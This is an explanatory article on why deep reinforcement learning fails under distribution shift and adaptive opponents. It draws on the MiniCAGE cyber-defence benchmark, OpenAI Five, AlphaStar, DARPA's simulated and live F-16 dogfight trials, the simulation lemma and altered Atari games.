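# Why deep reinforcement learning struggles in real-world adversarial settings

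## What is deep reinforcement learning, and what makes a setting adversarial?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. "Deep" refers to the neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function that turns the agent's observations into actions. Programs trained this way have beaten champions at Go, at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and at drone racing. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the most notable results have come from games and simulators, where an agent can gather a great deal of experience. Results elsewhere are less consistent, especially where other people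 or programs act to make the agent fail.

### The training loop

For example, in CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition and standard research test, each team submitted an agent to defend a simulated company network against attacker programs. At each time step, the defending agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*). The attacker begins each run, or episode, with full control of one user's machine, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), and tries to reach a critical server.

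In *SoK*, a review of deep reinforcement learning in computer security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) fully specify MiniCAGE, a replica of this task with 13 machines. The observation is a list of 78 numbers. Most record whether the attacker has scanned or broken into each machine, and how much control the attacker now has over it. The agent then picks one of 53 actions. It can do nothing, or do one of four things to a single machine: inspect it, plant a decoy service on it, remove an intruder who has only ordinary user rights, or restore it to a clean state.

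All the rewards are penalties, so a perfect score is zero. For each machine the attacker controls, the agent loses 0.1 points per turn if it is a user machine and 1 point if it is in the more sensitive enterprise section. The agent loses 10 points if the attacker successfully strikes the critical server. It also loses 1 point when it restores a machine. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) explains that this last penalty represents the disruption to a working system.

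The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. MiniCAGE uses a discount factor of 0.99, which shrinks a penalty by one per cent for each turn of delay. Suppose the attacker has just taken an enterprise machine. Restoring it at once brings a penalty of 1. Leaving it alone brings a penalty of 1 per turn, plus 10 if the attacker strikes the critical server ten turns later. After discounting, the ten turns add up to about 9.6 and the strike counts for about 9.0, so the return from waiting is roughly −18.6, compared with −1 for restoring the machine at once. The agent has to learn this preference by playing many episodes, a good number of which go very badly, because no programmer writes the calculation into the policy.

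Older forms of reinforcement learning used a table to store a separate score for each pairing of situation and action. Such a table is impractical for MiniCAGE, which distinguishes three levels of attacker activity and four levels of attacker access. That makes 12 conditions for one machine and 12¹³, about 107 trillion, for thirteen. Many of those combinations never arise in play, but the 2.5 million training steps that McFadden and colleagues used could cover only a small fraction of the rest. A neural network computes its output directly from the 78 numbers, so an adjustment made after one situation also changes the output in similar situations, which is called generalisation. It works well when situations that the network treats as similar call for the same action, and badly otherwise.

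The MiniCAGE agent has one small network that gives a probability to each action and another that predicts the return. After a batch of experience, the training algorithm compares the results with the second network's predictions. It makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, and it limits the size of each change so that one unusual batch cannot drastically change the policy.

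### States, actions and what the agent cannot see

Researchers write the loop down as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- a set of states, S, the situations that the system can be in;
- a set of actions, A;
- a reward function, R, which gives the reward for taking an action in a state;
- a transition rule, T, which gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action;
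- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1.

The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The name "Markov" refers to the mathematician Andrey Markov and to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model also assumes that T stays the same over time. McFadden and colleagues observe that computer security tends to violate such assumptions, because attackers adapt, systems evolve and defenders see little of what is going on.

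When the agent sees only part of the state, the problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is a classic paper on these problems. They include an extra function that determines what the agent observes in each state. MiniCAGE is partially observable. The agent can observe that an attacker has got into a machine without knowing how much control the attacker has, until the agent spends a turn inspecting the machine. A break-in also has a 5% chance of not showing up in the next observation.

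Two different states can therefore produce the same observation, and a policy that uses only the latest observation has to treat them alike. The usual remedy is to give the policy memory, either as a stretch of past observations or as a running estimate of how probable each hidden state is. Memory helps only if past observations contain evidence of the hidden state, and a stolen password that the attacker has not yet used may leave none.

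### Performance in training and in use

A policy has no score of its own. It scores well or badly somewhere, against someone. We can write this as

J(π, E, O),

the expected return of policy π in environment E against opponents O. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use an expression of this kind with two terms, the policy and the collection of environments. "Environment" normally covers everything the agent acts on, other actors included, and Kirk and colleagues note that one can treat other players mathematically as part of its dynamics. Opponents get a separate place here because they can react to π, which the laws of physics cannot.

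Training searches for the policy π that maximises J(π, E_train, O_train), but its performance in deployment is J(π, E_use, O_use). The training objective doesn't include E_use or O_use, so a high training score is evidence about deployment only to the extent that E_use and O_use resemble E_train and O_train.

An agent's performance depends on its opponents as much as on its surroundings. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain that once the other players' policies are fixed, finding the best reply to them reduces to a form of Markov decision process, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can tackle. The resulting policy, however, is a reply to those particular players. They also found that policies learned side by side can overfit to one another and then do poorly with unfamiliar partners or rivals.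 The network example shows the same effect. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, one defender averaged −19 against the attacker it had trained with and −104 against another on an identical network.

Self-play is a common way to supply O_train. The agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and nobody has to program them. But it faces only the opponents that its own training produces, which has left gaps even in superhuman Go programs.

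A policy's *training distribution* is the range of situations and opponents it encountered in training, and *distribution shift* is a difference between that range and what it encounters in use. A policy can also generalise poorly without any shift in the underlying distribution. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, the standard test trains a policy on 200 levels and scores it on the full range they were drawn from. A policy that has memorised its training levels will fail on the new ones, even though they are of the same kind. Moving from a simulator to the real world is harder because motion, sensor readings and typical situations may all change, though the reward usually stays the same. Much of the field's older work could not detect either problem because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, popular benchmarks tested policies in exactly the environment used for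 training.

Shift can also compound, because a policy's own actions affect which situations it encounters. Claypoole and colleagues found that two leading CAGE defenders generally cleared an intruder within one or two steps. Such policies get little practice with an intruder who stays longer, so a single early mistake in deployment could put them in a situation they have rarely seen.

The total loss is J(π, E_train, O_train) − J(π, E_use, O_use), and it splits exactly into two parts:

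[J(π, E_train, O_train) − J(π, E_use, O_train)] + [J(π, E_use, O_train) − J(π, E_use, O_use)].

The left bracket is the performance lost when the environment changes but the opponents stay the same. When E_train is a simulator and E_use is the real world, this loss is called the *sim-to-real gap*. The right bracket is the loss from new opponents. The sizes of the two depend on which change one makes first, so they are more a convention for dividing the total loss than a measurement. A small loss also doesn't prove that a policy is good. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random is likely to show no gap, since it does equally badly everywhere.

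Four causes of failure affect different parts of this expression. Data scarcity affects the search for π, because training can only estimate J from the episodes played. Kirk and colleagues define the problem with a fixed budget of steps and episodes. If that budget is too small, training may produce a policy that performs poorly even on E_train.

Brittleness is how steeply J falls when E changes slightly while the policy and opponents stay the same. Kirk and colleagues cite policies that did badly in slightly adjusted environments, and others that failed when only the random seed for the starting conditions changed.

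Ecological change means that the environment varies over time, so E becomes Eₜ. Players join and leave, companies update their software, organisers rewrite the rules, and people adjust to the policy's presence. The same policy π can therefore score well in its first month and badly in its tenth, and a test at a single moment, however realistic, would not reveal this.

An adaptive opponent responds to the policy, so O depends on π and the score becomes J(π, E, O(π)). If an opponent can find the most damaging reply, the relevant score is the minimum of J over all the opponents the policy might face. Ordinary training measures only the average, which can be excellent even when the minimum is terrible.

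### What makes a setting adversarial

A setting is adversarial when another actor gains from the agent's failure, can study the agent, and can adapt its own behaviour to what it learns. The actor can study the agent by watching it, playing against it or obtaining a copy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, uses broadly similar headings: the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

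A non-adversarial setting can still be noisy. A gust of wind can knock a drone off course, but wind has no goal and does not adapt to exploit the drone's weaknesses. The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew this distinction in the 1950s, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, by describing two kinds of devil. The Augustinian devil is disorder, which is hard to understand but does not change once a scientist has understood it. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who hides his policy and changes it when someone begins to discover it. A physicist can therefore fail many times before succeeding once, whereas a chess player, Wiener wrote, is "governed more by his worst moments than by his best moments".

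In MiniCAGE, for example, 5% of break-ins go unseen, and chance alone decides which ones. If the misses are independent, three in a row will happen once in 8,000 tries, a risk a defender can reasonably accept. But if some kind of break-in left no trace and an attacker worked out which, the attacker would use it every time, and three unseen break-ins in a row would become normal. The miss rate measured before then would be useless for predicting future misses.

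By this definition, a simulator that includes an attacker is not necessarily adversarial. CAGE Challenge 2 used three attackers that follow fixed rules. One knows the network's layout and heads for the critical server, another searches for a route, and the third does nothing and serves as a baseline. The two active attackers respond to events on the network, but they don't change their rules to exploit a particular defender's weaknesses. An agent can learn such rules much as it would learn the physics of a simulated drone. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 security papers and found that the kind of change researchers most often left unaddressed was change in other actors' behaviour, for example when they assumed a fixed attacker.

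Experience in robotics fits the distinction only loosely. In their survey, Tang and colleagues found the more mature real-world uses in walking and navigation, where the dynamics are relatively stable and easy to simulate. They found far fewer successes where robots interact with people or with one another. But many of those interactions are cooperative, and they attribute the shortage to the difficulty of simulating people and a lack of stable algorithms for groups of robots. Other actors seem to make training harder even when they are not adversarial.

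*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the Markov decision process to a "threatened" Markov decision process, in which rewards and transitions depend on the adversary's action as well as the agent's, and the agent estimates what the adversary will do next. This works against an opponent whose behavior is stable. If the adversary is also learning, the agent has to estimate behavior that keeps changing, and at least one of the framework's formal results holds only if the adversary's policy does not change.

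## How much experience does training need, and how much can the real world supply?

A training algorithm estimates J(π, E, O) from episodes the agent has played, and it usually needs an enormous number of them. OpenAI (2019) reported that its program for the video game Dota 2 had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years by the time it beat the world champions. An agent cannot get that much practice against real hackers or enemy pilots.

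*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies two conditions that successful applications of deep reinforcement learning tend to share. The agent can interact extensively with its target environment or a very accurate simulator, and the environment changes little afterwards. The survey's example is a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in the game itself. The survey is mainly about systems that serve people, such as health apps and tutoring software, which often meet neither condition. Opponents make both conditions even harder to meet.

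### Why trial and error needs so much data

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, makes about 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes. If the only reward came at the end, the algorithm would have a single result for judging all 20,000 decisions. Both won and lost games contain good and bad moves, so the algorithm can separate them only by averaging over many games.

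Suppose a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. After n games with the move and n without it, the measured difference between win rates has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). For the true difference of 0.01 to be twice that error, n has to be 20,000, so the comparison takes 40,000 games. An algorithm can learn about many moves from the same games, but it still needs many games to detect small advantages.

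Designers can add smaller rewards that arrive sooner, which researchers call reward shaping. Berner and colleagues rewarded events such as collecting resources, and found these extra signals important for successful training. But a policy may learn to collect the extra rewards in ways the designers didn't intend. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn of this in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, based on their work on simulated air combat. They add that shaping can rule out the best policies because the developer has already specified part of the solution. They preferred to start the agent on easier versions of the task and gradually make them harder.

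A lower discount factor also makes learning easier, because the return depends on fewer future events and varies less by chance. But it makes the policy short-sighted. With MiniCAGE's discount factor of 0.99, a 10-point penalty 500 turns away counts as only about 0.07 points now, so a defender gains almost nothing in training by guarding against an attacker who waits that long. Berner and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI Five with a horizon (roughly, how far ahead rewards still count) of three minutes. Once it was already skilled, they continued its training with longer horizons, up to 6 to 12 minutes, and it became stronger.

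The agent also has to explore, which means trying actions whose value it does not yet know. The simplest method is to pick a random action every so often, but this works badly when success requires a long sequence of correct choices. With two options at each step, random play gets 20 choices right in a row about once in a million attempts. StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build up an economy and an army, is much harder to explore this way because players face up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. In its *AlphaStar* post of October 2019, DeepMind put the chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge at almost nil. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it has not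 learned to use them, so trial and error steers it away from aircraft altogether.

DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, therefore began by imitating people. It trained on 971,000 recorded games, and imitation alone made it better than 84% of human players. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues trained one version with all of their techniques for using human data and another with no human data. The first reached a skill rating of 1,540 and the second 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" computer player. Such recordings are plentiful for a popular game, but few people would share recordings of their best cyberattacks.

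Finally, data go out of date as the policy changes. If a MiniCAGE defender restores a machine and then plays the next ten turns badly, the poor return counts against the restoration, even though a later version of the policy would have played those turns well. In an early version of OpenAI Five's training system, data could be several hours old when they reached the learning algorithm, and the policy had by then been updated thousands of times. Berner and colleagues found that learning from such data was often useless or harmful. In later tests, even a few minutes' delay slowed training significantly. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent.

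Those tests covered only about the first week of training, at a reduced scale. AlphaStar's designers managed to use their data twice by giving less weight to actions the current policy would be unlikely to take. But the general problem makes training harder for anyone who has few real encounters and so needs to reuse each one as often as possible.

### How much OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, at an average of 250 years of play per day. At 45 minutes a game, that comes to roughly half a billion games. It played 80% of them against the latest version of itself and the rest against older versions. When OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days, people played 7,257 games, about as many as the program played every four minutes in training.

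Some of this experience went into working out how to train the agent. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch with the final setup. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and the new agent beat the original in more than 98% of games. If its experience fell in proportion to the computing power, it still played for more than 8,000 years.

AlphaStar's total is less certain. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents together for 44 days, some of them built to find the others' weaknesses, and ran 16,000 matches at a time for each agent, but they do not convert this into years. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* announcement of January 2019 gave a figure of up to 200 years per agent for an earlier version that trained for 14 days. Vinyals later gave the games website Rock Paper Shotgun an estimate of roughly 200 years for the final version. That looks low,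 because 16,000 matches running at normal speed for 44 days would give each agent about 1,900 years of play, although the matches may have run more slowly. Either figure is far below OpenAI Five's. The games differ too much for a strict comparison, but learning from human recordings first probably reduced the amount of play AlphaStar needed.

OpenAI acknowledged that this much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulator, and called reducing it "a next challenge" for the field.

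### Why real opponents supply so little

A simulator can run thousands of matches at once, at any hour, whereas training against real opponents depends on when they show up. Crude automated attacks reach most company networks constantly, but skilled intrusions are much rarer, so most of the available data come from the attacks that matter least.

The consequences of failure also limit real-world training. Programs trained to fly simulated fighter jets started with no knowledge, not even a human's instinct to avoid the ground. "That means dying a lot. Hitting the ground, a lot," said Lee Ritholtz of Lockheed Martin, in remarks reported by Futurism. No air force would accept so many crashes with real aircraft. Gazi and colleagues point out that exploration is limited even in health apps, because users who receive too many unhelpful messages may delete the app.

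Mathematical guarantees are of limited help here. Theorists often measure a learning algorithm by its *regret*, the difference between the total reward that the best policy would have collected and what the algorithm collected while learning. Gazi and colleagues note that an algorithm can have a good bound on its total regret and still perform very poorly early on. If a bank's algorithm loses customers' money in the first month, the bank may not be able to keep using it long enough to benefit from later improvement.

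Some outcomes can be observed only after a long delay, if at all. A health programme may aim to improve a patient's heart health over six months, so researchers use earlier measurements that predict the result as a substitute reward. In security, a defender may never learn that an intruder got in. The logs then look normal, and an agent that learns from them will treat its failure as a success. Substitute rewards are also risky in security, because an attacker who learns that the defender's reward depends on the number of alarms can cause harm while setting off very few.

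Opponents also have reasons to hide their best methods. A secret way into a network loses much of its value once the defender has seen it, so an attacker may save it for an important target. Years of everyday encounters could therefore contain no example of the attack that ends up doing the most damage, and collecting more of the same data would not supply one. In Dota 2, by contrast, more games would eventually reveal most of what the other side can do.

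### Learning from records: offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on records of past decisions, without letting it act. This avoids the danger of exploration and uses data that an organisation may already have. The main difficulty is that the records contain no results for actions that nobody took.

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 break-ins. In 990 cases its staff first inspected the affected machine, and in ten they restored it at once. We want to know how well a policy that always restores would do. One standard method, importance sampling, multiplies each recorded reward by the weight

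w = π(a|s) / b(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in situation s, and b(a|s) is the probability that the staff took it. For the ten restorations the weight is 1/0.01, or 100. For the 990 inspections it is zero. The estimate therefore rests entirely on ten cases. If the staff had never restored a machine at once, b(a|s) would be zero for that action and the records would contain no evidence about it.

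Longer sequences make this worse, because the weights multiply across steps. If the staff took the new policy's preferred action half the time at each step, only one in 1,024 ten-step records would match the new policy throughout.

An alternative is to train a neural network to predict the return of each action, and choose actions using its predictions. The network predicts a return for every action, including those that never occur in the records. Suppose the records cover three of MiniCAGE's 53 actions, and the predictions for the other 50 are wrong by random amounts. Some will be far too high, and a policy that picks the action with the highest prediction will tend to pick one of those. An agent that could act would try the action, get a bad result and correct the prediction, but offline training can't try the action, so the error stays.

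The usual remedy is to make the algorithm cautious, and Gazi and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The algorithm can use a deliberately pessimistic estimate for actions with little data, or it can keep the new policy close to what the staff did. Both reduce the risk of a disastrous choice but make it hard to discover anything the staff never tried. Even plentiful data on an action can be misleading if the records leave out why the staff took it. For example, if staff restored machines only after a private warning of a serious attack, restoration will appear to cause bad outcomes.

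Opponents who adapt create a further problem. The records show how attackers behaved towards the staff, O(b) in the earlier notation, but the new policy will face O(π). Suppose attackers have learned that they usually get a spare turn while the staff inspect a machine. If a new policy always restores the machine at once, they may stop relying on that turn and instead spread to several machines before doing anything visible. Even a company that had tried every action thousands of times would have no record of this behaviour, because no attacker had a reason for it before the policy changed.

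### Learning a model to practise in

Model-based reinforcement learning instead uses the data to estimate the transition rule T and the reward function R, then uses these estimates to plan or to generate artificial experience. A few real encounters can support many simulated ones. The results depend on the model's accuracy, and small errors accumulate. A model with a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly has only about a 37% chance of getting a 100-step sequence entirely right. A policy trained in the model may also come to rely on the model's errors, since an action that works only because of an error still earns a reward there. Vinyals and colleagues chose a model-free method for AlphaStar partly to avoid the difficulties of planning with an imperfect model.

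The approach works better for modeling physics than for modeling people. An aircraft responds to its controls according to stable laws that engineers can measure and that apply to both sides. A model of an opponent describes how that opponent behaved in the past, so it helps little against methods the opponent has kept hidden.

Other methods need less data because they assume more. Pooling data from many users gives a steadier policy sooner, but biases it towards what suits the average user. Gazi and colleagues also discuss using causal knowledge to specify in advance which variables can affect which, though they knew of no real-world system that had learned this way while in use. Large language models add knowledge from their training text. In one experiment that Gazi and colleagues cite, a language model given only a few demonstrations and no further training outperformed conventional reinforcement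 learning agents on two simulated benchmarks.

The survey's best-developed real-world example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. It has been deployed four times, and its designers used data from earlier deployments to prepare for later ones. The app mostly decides whether to send a walking suggestion, and its users are not trying to defeat it. Learning from little data is much easier with two possible actions than with 10²⁶.

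### Air combat in a simulator

Air combat is a useful test because the physics is well understood, the opponent is trying to win, and real practice is expensive. In 2019 and 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. DeMay and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator. They considered reinforcement learning a good fit because the simulator ran much faster than real time and the game had fixed rules. They also gave the eight teams practice opponents, ranging from an aircraft flying in a straight line to an agent trained by self-play.

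The winner was a program by Heron Systems, a small company. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the program beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in the final in August 2020. Heron's Ben Bell said it had trained on over 4 billion simulations, which he equated to about 12 years of flying, according to Futurism. Twelve years divided by 4 billion is about a tenth of a second, so each "simulation" was presumably a single step, and the number of complete dogfights must have been far smaller. Twelve years is far less than OpenAI Five's 45,000, but it would still be a lot of flying to do in a real aircraft.

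The task was also much narrower than real air combat. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) describes a one-on-one fight with forward guns only. The agent had perfect information (The Next Web, 2020), so it did not have to find the enemy or interpret unreliable sensors. DeMay and colleagues tried to make the fight fair by showing the pilot matching information in a virtual reality headset, including the opponent's distance, relative altitude and closing speed. But pilots do not usually train in virtual reality, and GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute behind one of the competing programs, suggested the result might have been different in a real aircraft.

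According to DIGIT, a technology news site, Heron's program could not learn during the five-round match, while the pilot changed his tactics and survived longer each round. He still lost every round, and five rounds are too few to show whether he would eventually have found a way to win. The contest was also a poor test of the sim-to-real gap, because the programs competed in the same simulator in which they had trained, making E_use practically identical to E_train.

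### Air combat in a real aircraft

The next stage put the agents in a real aircraft before they faced real opponents. In December 2022, teams in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme had their agents fly the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot on board. The adversaries and weapons were still simulated. The Aviationist counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, including those of a separate Air Force programme. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager as saying that there were no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not say what the differences were or how large.

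In 2023 the X-62A flew against human-piloted F-16s. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes a gradual build-up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Across 21 test flights, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The safety pilots did not have to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* page, and on 2 May the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the aircraft while an AI piloted it. Johns Hopkins APL helped prepare that flight.

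Niles reported in *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* that the Air Force would not say who won the 2023 dogfights. Kohler's announcement also leaves out how many dogfights there were, what the pilots were allowed to do and how much simulated training the agents had. The announcement is good evidence that a learned policy can fly a real fighter close to another aircraft without an emergency, but the missing details make it very weak evidence about how well such a policy fights, or how it would do against pilots who had studied it for weeks.

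Even the safety record supports a smaller claim than it may seem to. Suppose that each flight has the same probability p of a failure that forces the safety pilot to take over, and that the flights are independent. The chance of 21 flights without a failure is (1 − p)²¹. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, we set the chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133.

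A policy that failed on about 13% of flights would still have a 5% chance of a perfect record. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take 299 flights without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take almost 3,000.

The calculation also relies on assumptions that favor the X-62A. Kohler's statement about the safety pilots covers the dogfights, which may not have taken place on all 21 flights. More importantly, almost 5,000 lines of software changed per flight on average. Kohler does not specify how many of these were in the learned policies and how many in the code around them. The fixes between flights probably made the aircraft safer, but if a change affects the risk of failure, earlier flights are no longer direct evidence about the new version. A final version that had flown five times without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 45%. After a single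 flight, the limit would be 95%.

The formula also holds only if future flights resemble past ones, and an enemy who had found a weakness in the policy would deliberately make future flights different.

Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026 that its engineers and students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School had trained an agent to evade missiles and then let it control the X-62A. The Aviationist reports that training used billions of simulated missions, while the real aircraft completed just over 100 "test points", which are individual trials within a flight. That is roughly ten million or more simulated missions for each real trial. The company described the outcome as "robust sim-to-real transfer" but did not publish a success rate, and the number of flights is unclear. If all 100 or so trials had succeeded and were independent, the same formula would put the failure rate below about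 3%. But trials on the same flight share an aircraft, a software version and the day's weather, so they provide less evidence than 100 separate flights would.

Lockheed Martin's engineers used the flights to correct the simulator and could send updated software to the aircraft within hours. They also tested programs that monitor whether the agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. This is a sensible use of scarce flight time, because a mismatch can reveal a problem before it causes a failure. The X-62A is due to receive a new radar, which would let testers check whether the agents can detect and identify threats for themselves.

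## How small a change can break a trained policy?

Even without an opponent, a policy can fail badly after a change that most people would hardly notice. In the Atari game Space Invaders, one agent's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 when researchers moved the player's shields one pixel to the right. Two other agents scored about the same after this change as before. Brittleness therefore depends on what a policy has learned as well as on the size of the change.

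### Shortcuts and early mistakes

Training makes successful actions more likely, whichever features of the observation the network used to choose them. If two features always appear together, the network can rely on either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) describes an example from Pong, a simple tennis game. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position shows roughly how high the ball is. Agents learned to estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which works only while the opponent keeps following the ball in the same way.

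Such a shortcut is hard to detect without changing the game. Researchers can map which parts of the screen influence the network, but in Pong these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would if the agent tracked the ball itself.

Mistakes can also compound, as with the CAGE defenders. One early error can lead to a state that was rare in training, where the policy is more likely to make further errors.

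### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how much a fixed policy's return can change when the transition rule changes slightly. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the return is at most 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Let T(s′|s) be the probability that the policy takes the system from state s to state s′ in the training environment, and T′(s′|s) the same probability after the change. Assume that in every state, the two distributions differ by at most ε in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If ε is 0.01, at most 0.5% of the probability moves to different next states.

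The expected returns from state s before and after the change are

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s) V(s′),

V′(s) = r(s) + γ Σ T′(s′|s) V′(s′).

We subtract the second line from the first, and add and subtract γ Σ T′(s′|s) V(s′):

V(s) − V′(s) = γ Σ [T(s′|s) − T′(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ T′(s′|s) [V(s′) − V′(s′)].

The first term is the cost of an error in the next step. The differences in probability add up to zero, so we can subtract the midpoint of the possible returns, 1/(2(1 − γ)), from every V(s′) without changing the sum. What remains of each V(s′) is at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) in size, so the whole term is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The second term is the cost of errors in later steps. It is at most γD, where D is the largest gap between V and V′ in any state. Therefore

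D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, so D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 49.5 out of a maximum return of 100. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because an error can reduce all later rewards and because a new error can occur at every step.

This worst-case figure is too high, as Lobel and Parr show. The original proof counts some probability more than once, even though a run that has already gone wrong cannot go wrong again in the same way. Their corrected formula gives a maximum loss of 33.1 for the same numbers, and a simple example reaches it. An agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. After the change, each step has a 0.5% chance of moving the agent to a state with no reward and no exit. The expected return drops from 100 to 66.9.

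The loss is this large because the agent can never recover and because future rewards are weighted so heavily. For the same ε, the corrected formula allows a loss of only about 4% of the maximum return if γ is 0.9, but 83% if γ is 0.999. In a task where the agent can easily undo a mistake, the actual loss may be close to zero.

The lemma applies to a policy that stays the same while the environment changes. But designers often want to know how much worse a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator will do than the best possible policy in the real environment. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the lemma's bound, or about 66 out of 100 in the example.

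A change that looks small can also make ε large. T(s′|s) includes the policy's choice of action, so if a slightly different image leads the network to choose a different action, the next state may be completely different even though the game's rules are the same. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) includes the policy's sensitivity, L, in a version of the lemma for environments without randomness. L limits how much the policy's action can change for a given change in the state. If γ is 0.9 and a change in the state or action changes the next state by at most half as much, raising L from 0.5 to 1 makes the part of the bound due to wrong dynamics more than four times as large.

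### Altered Atari games

*Schema Networks* (2017) tested A3C, a leading deep reinforcement learning algorithm at the time, on altered versions of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. When the paddle was a few pixels higher than in training, A3C averaged 0.6 points, though its scores varied widely. The paper has no A3C score for the original game, so it does not show how much the change lowered A3C's score. A rival method, which learned cause and effect in the game and used this to plan, averaged 41 points with the raised paddle and 36 in the standard game.

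*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) compared an A3C agent's scores in the original Breakout and in variants of the game. The agent scored over 400 points in the original and at most 3 in the variants. Several ways of training the same network further on the variants also failed.

Making a game harder can lower anyone's score, so a drop does not prove that the agent relied on a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues therefore built HackAtari, a set of variations that mostly make games easier or change only how they look. They create the variations by editing the game's memory while it runs. They tested six deep reinforcement learning algorithms, each trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The table compares scores for three of the algorithms, DQN, PPO and IMPALA,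 before and after some of the changes.

| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stays still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout | All bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
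| Kangaroo | No enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| StarGunner | Flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The Pong result is good evidence that DQN and PPO had learned a shortcut. The ball moves as before and the opponent is, if anything, weaker, yet both agents went from winning easily to losing heavily. IMPALA lost only three points, so an agent can learn Pong without depending as heavily on the opponent's paddle. Averaged over all the variations, IMPALA still scored above expert human players, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also tested on people.

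In that comparison, about 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in one game, whose variation added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, whose variation changed the maze.

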